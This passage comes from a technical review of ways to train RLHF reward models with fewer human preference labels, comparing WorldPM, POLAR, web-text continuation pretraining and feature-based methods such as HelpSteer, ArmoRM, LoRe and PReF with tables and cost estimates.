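Label efficiency depends more on how well WorldPM learns from the comparisons later used to fine-tune it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without the forum training on three datasets: about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, 100,000 from UltraFeedback and 800,000 from a group called RLHFlow. The "5%" and "10%" gains they report are relative, so a rise of 4.4 points, from 65.9 to 70.3, appears as 6.7%. The table gives the actual scores, first without forum training and then with it.

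| Model and test | 7,000 | 100,000 | 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Arena votes | 63.3 → 64.9 | 63.2 → 63.9 | 66.2 → 66.8 |
| 7B, planted flaws (OffsetBias) | 78.9 → 86.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 83.4 → 85.7 |
| 7B, Arena Hard, best of 64 | 65.9 → 70.3 | 67.9 → 72.1 | 72.4 → 74.6 |
| 72B, Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| 72B, code (MBPP-Plus) | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
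| 72B, Arena Hard, best of 64 | 88.5 → 89.7 | 89.2 → 90.4 | 90.4 → 90.8 |

The gain mostly shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows. Averaged over all 18 tests of the reward models themselves, the 72-billion-parameter model gained 3.3 points with 7,000 comparisons, 1.4 with 100,000 and 0.3 with 800,000. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 2.6, 1.2 and 1.3 points.

All of these scores except Arena Hard include the style adjustment, which hides part of the benefit of forum training. In the test with planted factual errors, forum training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 78.3% to 82.2% after 7,000 comparisons. Without the adjustment, the score rose from 51.9%, about as good as guessing, to 65.1%. RLHF trains a policy against the unadjusted score, so the larger gain is more relevant.

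The Arena Hard results for the 7-billion-parameter model suggest that forum training greatly reduces the number of labeled comparisons needed. The model scored 70.3 with forum training and 7,000 comparisons. Without forum training, it scored 67.9 with 100,000 comparisons and 72.4 with 800,000. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons, the model would need about 300,000 to reach 70.3 without forum training, over 40 times as many.

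That figure is not reliable, because the three datasets differ in more than size. Without forum training, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted the Arena votes no better after 100,000 UltraFeedback comparisons than after 7,000 from HelpSteer2. On RewardBench's hardest chat questions, it scored 77.5% with UltraFeedback and 81.3% with HelpSteer2. The source of the labels matters at least as much as their number. Wang and colleagues describe all three as human preference datasets, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists UltraFeedback among those with automatic labels, so its 100,000 comparisons are not human judgements. To measure the saving properly, one would train models on random subsets of a single human-labelled dataset, with and without WorldPM, and see how many labels each model needs to reach the same score.

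Although the votes are free, training on them costs money. The 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens, so training the largest model took about 1.3 × 10²² operations by the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token). That is about 9,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, the training would cost about $18,000, enough to buy 14,000 comparisons at the $1.30 each estimated by Banerjee and colleagues. A developer who needs only 7,000 labels would do better to buy more labels than to repeat the training. But Qwen released the model, so others can start from it without paying to repeat the forum training.

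### Results in other hands

Unlike Anthropic, Wang and colleagues also trained a policy against reward models with and without the forum stage. They fine-tuned both reward models on the same in-house comparisons and used them to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model. The policy trained with WorldPM scored higher on all five in-house tests, by between 1.1 points (open question answering) and 7.9 points (code). Its Arena Hard score rose from 91.1 to 93.1, while its Alpaca Eval score barely changed. The researchers don't say how many comparisons they used, so the experiment shows that the forum stage improved the reward model but not that it reduced the number of labels needed.

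A test at NVIDIA was less favourable to WorldPM. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports on two reward models trained on 82,000 comparisons, over half of them from human-annotated datasets. One started from WorldPM and the other from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the assistant version of the same language model. The WorldPM version led early in training, but the other finished ahead on RewardBench, 95.2% to 94.1%. The WorldPM version was 3.3 points behind on the hard chat questions, the kind of test where WorldPM should be strongest.

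This fits Anthropic's results, where PMP mainly sped up learning from small datasets. It also suggests that the advantage can disappear at around 80,000 comparisons, sooner than Qwen's own results imply. But this is one pair of runs on a test where scores are already near the maximum, and using the assistant version as the baseline may have helped the baseline. RewardBench is also an imperfect predictor of RLHF results. The NVIDIA researchers found that the highest-scoring reward model did not always train the best policy, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the same warning about reward-model benchmarks in general.

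WorldPM did better in another outside test. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four policies with a version of WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. It had the best average of the conventional reward models for all four policies, but trailed the paper's own method. The other conventional models had at most 27 billion parameters, so WorldPM's larger size may explain its lead.

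### Saving subjective labels

The flat subjective curves matter because developers need people most for subjective judgements. WorldPM's largest gains are on questions where human labels were already the easiest to replace. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check whether a story is moving or an explanation suits its reader. Wang and colleagues make this point too, and say that progress on subjective questions depends more on better annotation and better ways of modelling preferences than on additional pretraining data.

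Forum training still helps with subjective labels. It improved agreement with the Arena votes in all six fine-tuning comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.9 points, and the policy trained with WorldPM gained 4.6 points on Qwen's in-house test of creative writing. The features that WorldPM learns from votes are evidently useful to a later reward model even when its own scores don't match people's tastes. But a developer mainly interested in subjective labels might get most of the benefit from a third of the votes. Before fine-tuning, performance on the subjective tests stopped improving at around 3 million pairs. After fine-tuning, subjective scores fluctuated between the versions trained on 5, 10 and 15 million pairs, with only a loose upward trend.

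The reward model's design may also be a limit. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of creative texts matched for objective quality. Models that output only a score, as WorldPM does, were right 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, and models with 27 billion parameters did worse than ones with 7 billion. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first were right 81.8% of the time.

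## Pretraining a reward model without any preferences: POLAR and web-text continuations

WorldPM's forum votes are free to collect, but each is still a person's judgement. Two other methods pretrain a reward model on comparisons that involve no judgement of quality. POLAR, short for policy discriminative learning, trains the model to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model. Reward-based scaling trains it to recognise which passage follows a given one in a document. Both methods can produce almost unlimited comparisons, but it is less clear how much of what the model learns from them relates to human preferences.

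### Recognising the same author

Dou and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, built most of POLAR's training data from ordinary text. They took the opening of a document, up to 1,024 tokens long, and picked two language models at random from a pool of 184. The first model wrote two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the second wrote one, B. The reward model reads the opening x with two continuations and returns a single score for the pair. Training minimises

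loss = −log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with A₁ added as a reference. The reward model learns to score A₂ above B because A₂ has the same author as A₁, even if B is the better piece of writing.

The pool contained 53 pretrained models, 53 assistants and 78 checkpoints saved during the training of one other model. Together they generated 3.6 trillion tokens, about 99% of them from models without assistant training. When a model repeated itself in a loop, the researchers shortened the repetition but kept enough to show the pattern, because it helps identify which model wrote the text, though it doesn't indicate what people prefer.

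### The density-ratio argument

The theoretical case for POLAR rests on the formula behind DPO. For a policy that starts at π_init and should end at a target π*, the reward is

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_init(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

A response should get a high reward if the target policy would write it much more often than the initial policy would. If the target policy writes a response 3% of the time and the initial policy writes it 1% of the time, the reward is β · log 3, or about 1.1β. If we pick one of the two policies at random and it writes this response, the odds are three to one that we picked the target. So a model that is good at telling which policy wrote a response has, in effect, learned the reward.

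POLAR's loss estimates a slightly different ratio. With unlimited data, the best score for a response is log(p/q), where p is the probability that the model that wrote the reference would write the response, and q is the probability that another model from the pool would. The pool therefore takes the place of π_init, which is reasonable if the policy being trained resembles the pool's models.

The match may get worse during training, because POLAR stays fixed while the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) warns that a discriminator fitted only to the initial policy can keep rewarding cues that no longer distinguish the policy's responses from the target's. Its method repeatedly refits the discriminator to recent responses. POLAR's varied pool of policies may make it less vulnerable to this problem than a discriminator fitted to only one.

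The argument also works for any target, good or bad. Given references from a careless model, POLAR would train a policy to be careless. Dou and colleagues intend this, because they want pretraining to be neutral between criteria and a second stage to supply human criteria.

### Ranked examples and reference answers

In that second stage, company staff ranked three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best response serves as the reference, and the loss trains the reward model to score the second-best above the worst. The loss directly uses only one of the three comparisons in each ranking.

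The finished model still needs a reference whenever it scores a response. *POLAR 7B*, the page for the larger of the two released models, gives the example of a question about China's capital, with "Beijing" as the reference and "Beijing" or "Shanghai" as the response to score. To train policies, the researchers got references for 1.25 million prompts from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, without human annotators.

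A correct response can score poorly because it differs from the reference, as one of the researchers' own examples shows. The prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference says three. An exact copy of the reference scores 0.69, and a light rewording scores −1.34. A response that spells out the word and correctly counts three scores −6.48, which is much closer to the −9.52 for a wrong answer than to the copy's score.

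In another example, the task is to summarise the novel *Dune* in one witty sentence. A new and apt joke scores −6.92, and a near-copy of the reference that wrongly adds wizards scores −7.71. POLAR ranks the two correctly, but under the Bradley–Terry formula that gap implies only a 69% chance that the better joke is preferred. A response that improves on its reference also has no obvious way to score higher than a copy, which limits what a policy can learn.

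### Accuracy on human preferences

The main accuracy test, the RMB benchmark, has 3,162 questions with ranked responses. The reward model receives the top response as a reference and is correct if it scores the second response above the third. POLAR-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, was correct on 81.0% of science and technical questions, compared with 54.8% for the best conventional reward model. On creative writing, the scores were 85.5% and 57.9%.

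The advantage is smaller than these two categories suggest. Judging by the reported percentages, each contains only about 80 questions. Over the whole test, the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR scored 74.0%, compared with 72.4% for Skywork-Reward, a conventional 27-billion-parameter model. That is still a good result for a model one-fifteenth the size, and POLAR-7B beat the fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by 5.8 points on average.

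Much of the advantage in the two categories comes from having the reference. The researchers also tried measuring how similar each response was to the reference, using an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors. This method scored 72.9% on science and 78.1% on creative writing, far above the conventional reward models, though only 65.5% overall. The conventional models were also given the reference, but they had not been trained to use one, and it often lowered their scores.

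Dou and colleagues reply that the vectors capture surface similarity, while POLAR measures whether two responses reflect the same policy. POLAR's higher overall score supports this claim only in part, because most of the difference comes from fine-tuning on human rankings. Before fine-tuning, the smaller POLAR scored 66.3%, less than a percentage point above the vectors.

### Training policies with POLAR

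The benefit of the pretraining is clearer in policy training. In the four-policy experiment where WorldPM trailed POLAR, the researchers averaged each policy's scores over 20 benchmarks. Training with POLAR-7B as the reward model raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 47.4 to 56.3, while training with WorldPM raised it to 49.6. Qwen2.5-32B's average rose from 64.5 to 70.5 with POLAR-7B and to 67.2 with WorldPM.

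In these runs, POLAR could use 1.25 million reference answers from stronger models, and the other reward models did better without them. To separate the effects of the pretraining and the references, the researchers trained versions of the reward model without the pretraining and without the references, on the same human rankings. The table shows the average score of one policy, InternLM3-8B, after training with each version.

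| Reward model used | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before RLHF) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Rankings and references | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Pretraining, rankings and references | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pretraining added 3.2 points for the 1.8-billion-parameter reward model and 2.4 for the 7-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, pretraining accounts for a little over a third of the total gain, and the human rankings account for nearly half. The smaller model with pretraining trained a better policy than the larger model without it. Reward models that skipped pretraining were still competitive at predicting preferences, so most of this benefit would not have shown up in an accuracy test alone.

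Fine-tuning models directly on the references worked less well than using the references with POLAR. It left InternLM3-8B's average at 56.4, and Qwen2.5-32B reached 65.8, compared with 70.5 with POLAR.

These experiments don't show that POLAR needs fewer labels, because every version used the same 150,000 rankings. Dou and colleagues claim a dramatic saving by comparing POLAR with competitors that they say used tens of millions of labelled examples. But their figure for WorldPM counts forum votes, which nobody had to pay for. They also say the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward used 40 million examples, but elsewhere in the paper they say it was trained on 80,000 pairs. If 80,000 is right, POLAR used nearly twice as many labelled examples as Skywork-Reward.

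Pretraining POLAR-7B also took 912 Nvidia H800 chips 175 hours, or about 160,000 chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed for WorldPM, that is $319,000, enough for about 245,000 human comparisons at $1.30 each. This excludes the cost of generating the 3.6 trillion tokens. As with WorldPM, others can avoid these costs by starting from the released models. They would still need references, and the researchers acknowledge that good ones are costly to produce. Their early trials suggest that an answer to a different question with similar reasoning can sometimes be used as the reference instead.

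POLAR follows a scaling law on its own task, which is recognising authors. Across five models with between 50 million and 1 billion parameters, doubling the size cut the loss by about 3%. But the two released models predicted preferences about equally well, even though one is four times the size of the other.

### The true continuation against the others

POLAR needs a large pool of models to write its training data. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used web text instead. They joined web pages on mathematics into a long stream and cut it into chunks of 1,536 tokens, with the first 512 as the prompt and the other 1,024 as the response. They treated each prompt's true continuation as preferred to those from other chunks in the same training batch, which are called in-batch negatives.

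Suppose a batch has three chunks. The first might be a problem about finding the height of a room whose floor measures 24 by 48 feet and whose diagonal is 56 feet, with the answer, 16 feet, in its continuation. The other two might be about the path of light and the volume of a prism. The reward model scores every prompt with every continuation. The scores below are invented.

| | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 |
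|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Prompt 3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The three scores on the diagonal belong to true continuations, and the other six are negatives. Each negative is compared with the true continuation in its row. For prompt 1, the gaps are 0.8 and 1.5, which give losses of 0.37 and 0.20. For prompt 2, the model wrongly scores continuation 1 above the true one, which gives a loss of 0.85. The average loss over all six comparisons is 0.40.

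A batch of B chunks gives B(B − 1) comparisons, so a batch of 32 gives 992. The full training set of 11 million tokens has only about 7,000 chunks, but in batches of 32 it gives about 220,000 comparisons.

### Centring the scores

The Bradley–Terry loss would not change if every score in the table rose by 100. Fan and colleagues therefore added a centring term, which penalises scores for being far from zero:

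centring term = average over prompts of [(true continuation's score)² + mean of (negatives' scores)²].

In the example, this term comes to 0.71. The researchers multiply it by 0.01, so it adds only 0.007 to the loss. If every score were 100 higher, it would add about 200.

The term matters for best-of-N, probably because it squares the scores and so penalizes extreme ones most heavily. A single bad response with an abnormally high score is enough to beat 31 better ones. Fixing the zero point doesn't explain the benefit, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change which response wins. Shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change the winner either.

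The researchers tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by using the reward model to choose among N solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. With centring, accuracy rose with N and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small N and eventually fell below that of choosing at random. The best gain over an untrained reward model was about 5 points with centring and 2.8 without.

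Reward models trained on ordinary preference data may need something similar. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) traces over-optimisation partly to the Bradley–Terry loss, which makes the model's internal features vary too widely in size. To counter this, it adds a penalty that pushes the scores in each batch to sum to zero.

### Gains over an untrained scoring head

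In the main result, Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model trained in batches of 32, gained 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the benchmark used to test WorldPM. Its score rose by 16.1 points on mathematics questions and 5.4 points on safety questions.

Those figures are the largest gains reached during training over the same language model with an untrained scoring head, the layer that turns its features into a score. Most questions in RewardBench 2 offer one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gets about 25%, and models with untrained heads averaged 26%. Almost any training that connects the head to useful features should improve on that, which may explain how a mathematics corpus raised safety scores. The absolute scores are therefore more informative than the gains.

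| Starting model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.8 | 57.0 |

Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on 26 million curated comparisons, scores 74.7 on RewardBench 2 when built on the same 3-billion-parameter Llama family. Its smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 61.3 and beats the 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text.

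Larger batches raised the peak gain on RewardBench 2, from 1.0 point with batches of 8 to 6.7 with 16 and 7.7 with 32. The quality of the text mattered too. A second mathematics collection, which had also proved less useful for ordinary language-model pretraining, gave a gain of 5.3 points.

Where the researchers cut the text had the biggest effect. Allowing cuts in the middle of a sentence gave the full 7.7 points, while cutting only between sentences gave 0.8. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the negatives. Their sentence-preserving procedure discarded many passages, so the chunks left in a batch came from unrelated pages and were easy to tell apart. When cuts could fall anywhere, many chunks in a batch came from the same page, and the model had to follow the argument to find the right continuation.

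This is plausible, but the two procedures differ in more than the difficulty of the negatives. Cutting mid-sentence also leaves a grammatical clue, because the true continuation has to finish the sentence. One could separate the two effects by keeping the same pages together in each batch and changing only the position of the cut.

### Coherence and preference

With enough data, the score that minimises the web-text loss is the logarithm of the ratio between a continuation's probability after the prompt and its probability in general. A language model can already estimate both probabilities, so this ratio would need no further training, and it would be a more demanding baseline than an untrained head.

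People prefer responses that fit the prompt, so this signal overlaps with human preferences. When the researchers ran a Skywork reward model on some of their web text, it scored the true continuations about 4 points higher than the others on average. But an assistant's two candidate responses usually both fit the prompt. For example, "The room is 16 feet high" and "the room is 18 feet high" are equally coherent replies, so the choice between them depends on which is correct. Web text helps identify the correct reply only to the extent that right answers follow questions more often than wrong ones. It contains even less information about how much detail a reader wants.

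Fan and colleagues say their method could use any text, and describe mathematics as a convenient test case because it lets them separate gains in the training subject from gains elsewhere. They have not yet shown that the method works as well on text without mathematics' tight logical structure. They also argue that in-batch negatives discourage shortcuts because these negatives share the true continuation's topic, vocabulary and format.

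The untrained head, included as a control, did surprisingly well in policy training. The researchers trained two Llama assistants on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average for the same prompt. The table gives each assistant's best accuracy, in per cent, over five passes through the data. MATH is a set of competition problems.

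| Source of reward | 3B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 8B, MATH | 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Better of two Skywork models | 43.9 | 83.3 | 46.5 | 88.4 |

The smaller assistant gained 15.2 points on MATH with the web-text reward model, but it gained 13.1 points with an untrained head, whose scores were random. Perhaps those scores happened to favour responses in a format the automatic checker could read. Compared with the untrained head, training on web text added between 0.7 and 2.1 points in all four cases, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

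### Adding human preferences afterwards

In the experiment most relevant to label efficiency, Fan and colleagues used web text as a preliminary training stage, as Anthropic had used forum votes. They trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B on the same mixture of public preference datasets. The plain pretrained model gained 6.5 points on RewardBench 2, and the one that had first gone through the web-text stage gained 10.4. But the ordinary assistant version gained 13.1 without that stage.

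Training on the web text looks worthwhile for a developer who has only a pretrained model. Most developers can start from an assistant version of the model, and the experiment doesn't show whether the web text would improve on that. The experiment also used only one amount of preference data, so the number of labels saved is unknown.

A cheap alternative to this method is to have GPT-4o write and judge the responses. The researchers estimate that this would cost roughly $5,700 for about 850,000 comparisons, or two-thirds of a cent each. They present web text as a way to reduce the cost of human feedback, not to replace it.

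## Teaching the features first: supervised representation learning

A reward model trained on comparisons has to learn both which features of a response matter and how much each one counts. If someone prefers a short, correct answer to a long, wrong one, that choice doesn't show whether to reward brevity or correctness. POLAR and the web-text method shape the features without anyone specifying which ones matter. In supervised representation learning, people (or models standing in for them) instead provide information about the features, so the scarce comparisons only have to set each feature's weight.

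### Why fewer features need fewer comparisons

The statistical argument applies to a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that after n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The error is the typical difference between the fitted and the true score gaps on the pairs in the data, and C is a constant. To keep the error fixed, n has to grow roughly in proportion to d.

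A language model's features are usually its outputs with the last layer removed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 of them. A reward built on ten attributes, such as correctness and clarity, would need about 410 times fewer comparisons, or about 315 times fewer if we keep the log term and require 95% confidence.

In the standard theory of logistic regression, the squared error in a score gap averages about 4d/n for d features and n comparisons when most pairs are close calls. With ten attributes as features and 1,000 comparisons, the squared error is 0.04, so a typical error is 0.2, which would turn a true 69% preference into a prediction between 65% and 73%. With 4,096 features, the same accuracy would take about 410,000 comparisons.

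If the ten attributes leave out something people care about, though, more labels can't remove the resulting error. Suppose people also care about wit, and ignoring it puts the typical score gap off by 0.4. The ten-attribute model would still be more accurate than the full one up to about 100,000 comparisons. Beyond that it would be less accurate, because its error can't fall below 0.4.

The bound also covers only pairs like those in the data. Zhu and colleagues construct cases where some responses hardly ever appear in the comparisons, so a policy that simply picks the highest-scoring response does badly no matter how many comparisons are collected.

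### Feature traces

Robotics researchers developed ways to teach features separately. Suppose someone wants a household robot to carry coffee without passing over a laptop. They could demonstrate a good path, but the robot might infer that they like curved paths. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) lets the person teach closeness to the laptop as a separate feature. The person moves the robot's arm to where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, then draws it away until the distance feels safe. The recording of this movement is called a feature trace. The person only has to make sure that the feature keeps getting weaker, without giving it a numerical value.

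An average trace had 31 recorded positions. Each should score higher than every later one, so the trace gives 465 ordered pairs. A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the same logistic loss as the Bradley–Terry model, plus a term that gives all the starting points one value and all the end points another. As with InstructGPT's rankings, the pairs overlap heavily, so they provide much less information than 465 separate judgements would.

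Once the robot has its features, it can learn their weights from a few demonstrations. The researchers tested this on tasks whose true reward depended on one, two or three features. Their method used up to ten traces per feature and then one, two or three demonstrations in total. The baseline learned everything from 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations, each about twice as long as a trace. The baseline eventually learned a good reward on the one-feature task, but with two or three features its reward stayed further from the true one.

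Experts provided those traces. Twelve volunteers also taught features, using a mouse to drag a simulated arm because the pandemic had closed the lab. Adding one volunteer-taught feature to a robot that already knew the others still beat the baseline, but a reward built entirely from volunteer-taught features did not reliably do so. The baseline had the advantage of expert demonstrations on the real arm, but the errors in several noisy features also seem to add up.

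### Similarity questions

A trace works only for a feature that the teacher can name and act out. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, instead showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most similar. If the two chosen movements are A and B, the network learns features that minimise

loss = max(dist(A, B) − dist(A, C) + margin, 0),

plus the same expression with A and B swapped. Here dist is the squared distance between two movements' features. The loss pulls A and B together and pushes C away until it is further off by at least the margin. Choosing one pair out of three carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, slightly more than a comparison. The answer doesn't reveal which movement is better, so the same features can serve people with opposite preferences.

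In simulation, the researchers compared the methods using equal numbers of answers. On a robot arm whose movements took 2,037 numbers to describe, 1,000 similarity answers led to better predictions of new preferences than 1,000 preference comparisons did, but 100 similarity answers gave no benefit. A network with random features often beat one pretrained on preferences. The researchers suggest that pretraining on preferences can give a network features that merely correlate with people's choices in the training data, and that this is worse than starting from scratch. Anthropic's experiment with scrambled rankings suggested a similar risk.

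Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 comparisons. The features learned from their pooled answers predicted the two true features about twice as well as random features did. They also improved predictions of each person's preferences, though by much less than in simulation. Leaving out a person's own similarity answers made almost no difference to that person's result, so the features can be learned from other people's answers. Some participants struggled to say which movements were alike when both features changed at once, and their answers may have depended on which feature they cared about more.

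Traces take less effort if the teacher knows which features to teach. Three features took 30 short movements, while the similarity method used 1,000 answers to learn two. With either method, the effort is made once, and it is worthwhile when many rewards share the same features. Answering a thousand questions would not make sense for one robot owner who could answer 70 comparisons instead, but it would for a manufacturer with thousands of customers.

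### Attribute ratings

The attributes of a text are easier to rate than to demonstrate. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2023) collected 37,000 responses with ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They collected these ratings because ordinary comparisons don't record why one response is better, so a reward model trained on them may learn to favor length instead.

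*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes their second dataset, which has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three people rated every response from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes. The reward model has five outputs instead of one, and training minimises the squared difference between its predictions and the ratings. In principle, the last step then needs no comparisons, because the predicted helpfulness rating can already be used to rank responses.

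The researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four datasets and tested it on RewardBench. It scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 79.1% with the public Open Assistant dataset, 73.9% with Anthropic's comparisons and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer. *HelpSteer2* attributes part of its dataset's success to the ratings, which carry more information than a choice between two responses. But the first HelpSteer had more responses rated on the same five attributes, and it came last. Most of the 23-point difference between the two must come from something else, probably better responses and more careful annotation.

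The annotation was more careful. As the researchers clarified their guidelines and removed unreliable work, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They discarded about half of the annotations. Even so, three ratings for each of five attributes on 21,362 responses come to about 320,000 ratings, so "ten thousand pairs" greatly understates the human effort. On RewardBench's optional section, which draws on older preference datasets, the HelpSteer2 model had the lowest score of the four, 66.5%, though the four scores spanned only 2.3 points.

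ArmoRM, an open reward model used as a baseline for WorldPM, completely separates features from weights. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) froze an 8-billion-parameter reward model that several of them had helped train on comparisons for an earlier paper. They then fitted a linear layer to predict 19 rated attributes from the frozen model's 4,096 features. The fitting can run on an ordinary processor. Some of the ratings came from AI systems.

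A second small network, called the gate, uses the prompt to set the weight of each attribute. Safety can then outweigh the other attributes when a user asks for something dangerous, but count for little in a mathematics problem. The researchers trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten comparison datasets. ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the reward model it started from.

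The gate removes most of the statistical advantage of having few attributes. Fixed weights would require fitting only 19 numbers, and by the 4d/n formula, about 1,900 comparisons would reduce the typical error to 0.2. The gate, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, has about 6.3 million weights. ArmoRM is therefore better evidence that attributes make a reward model accurate and easy to inspect than that they reduce the number of comparisons needed. Its accuracy also didn't carry over to the Arena votes, where the model trained on Stack Exchange votes did better.

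### Features described in words

A language model can also do the rating. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts for 13 features, including factuality, readability and "too long", and had a language model score every response on each. They added the response's length as a fourteenth feature and used logistic regression on human comparisons to set the weights. The only human work on the features is choosing and describing them, but the system has to query a language model 13 times for each response.

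The researchers compared the compositional model with a conventional reward model built on the same 3-billion-parameter network, Flan-T5. Each reward model chose the best of 16 responses, and Anthropic's Claude judged the choice against a random response from the same set. On Anthropic's data, the compositional model's choices won 74% of the time and the conventional model's 59%. On a set of forum answers, the figures were 58% and 56%, a difference small enough to be chance. When GPT-3.5 scored the features instead, the compositional model's win rate rose to 81% on Anthropic's data and 67% on the forum answers.

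Having only 14 weights also made the results more stable. The researchers trained two models of each type on separate halves of the data, then used one to pick the best of up to 256 responses and the other to score the choices. As the number of responses grew, the conventional models' scores diverged, while the compositional models' scores stayed close. In a simulated test of over-optimisation, the compositional model's scores also stayed close to the true scores for longer.

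These experiments used 10,000 to 20,000 comparisons, far more than should be needed to fit 14 weights. The formula suggests that 1,400 would be enough for a typical error of 0.2. After that, more labels would add little, and improvement would require better features or a better model to score them.

### Basis rewards learned from many people

Two methods from 2025 learn features from comparisons alone, using differences in people's choices. Recommender systems similarly find a few dimensions of taste that many customers share, then place each new customer on them. In these methods, the dimensions are base reward functions, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of them.

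Suppose one base function measures detail and another measures friendliness. Response A scores 2 and 0 on them, and response B scores 0.5 and 1. A user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 scores A at 1.6 and B at 0.6, and so prefers A. A user with the weights reversed scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.9, and so prefers B. In practice, the functions have no names. Training fits them and everyone's weights together, using comparisons that record who made each choice. For a new user, the functions stay fixed and only the weights need fitting.

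*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) computed each base function as a linear combination of 4,096 frozen features from an existing reward model, and tried between 2 and 50 functions. The table compares its accuracy in predicting new users' choices with that of a single reward fitted to the same features and shared by all users.

| New users | Comparisons from each | Single reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
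| 643 participants in PRISM, an international survey | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| 1,000 simulated users with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| 20 annotators of summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |

The ten-point gain from four answers seems too large to come only from learning each user's tastes, since four choices between two responses can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user, and fewer if some of the answers are noisy. In the summary experiment, Bose and colleagues learned the base functions from 20 other annotators. LoRe led the single reward by 2.4 points with 150 comparisons from each annotator, and by 6.2 with 100. The new users' tastes were the same in both cases, so some of the larger lead must reflect the single reward having too little data to fit well. The same may be true on PRISM, where the functions came from only about 2,500 comparisons. One could check by giving each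 new user a stranger's weights and measuring how much accuracy falls.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar method, PReF, on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons, which PReF used to fit that person's weights. Each then made 15 more, between GPT-4o's ordinary response and a version adapted to them, without knowing that the task had changed. They preferred the adapted version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This doesn't show that they preferred it because it was tailored to them individually, since most of the volunteers may have liked the same changes. Showing some of them responses adapted to another volunteer would have tested this.

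PReF learned its base functions from simulated users. A language model played 84 users, each with two traits such as a taste for short answers, and made 100 choices for each. The researchers used simulation because learning the functions reliably requires many people to judge the same pairs, and most public datasets lack such shared judgments. A new user answers only 10 to 20 questions, chosen because PReF's predictions of the answers are uncertain, but the method still depends on a large shared dataset, either collected or simulated. A later method, Meta Reward Modeling, adds meta-learning to basis rewards.

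The number of useful base functions seems to be small. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six functions. But they used PRISM prompts with simulated judgements, and real people may differ from one another in more ways than users simulated by a language model.

### Length and other spurious features

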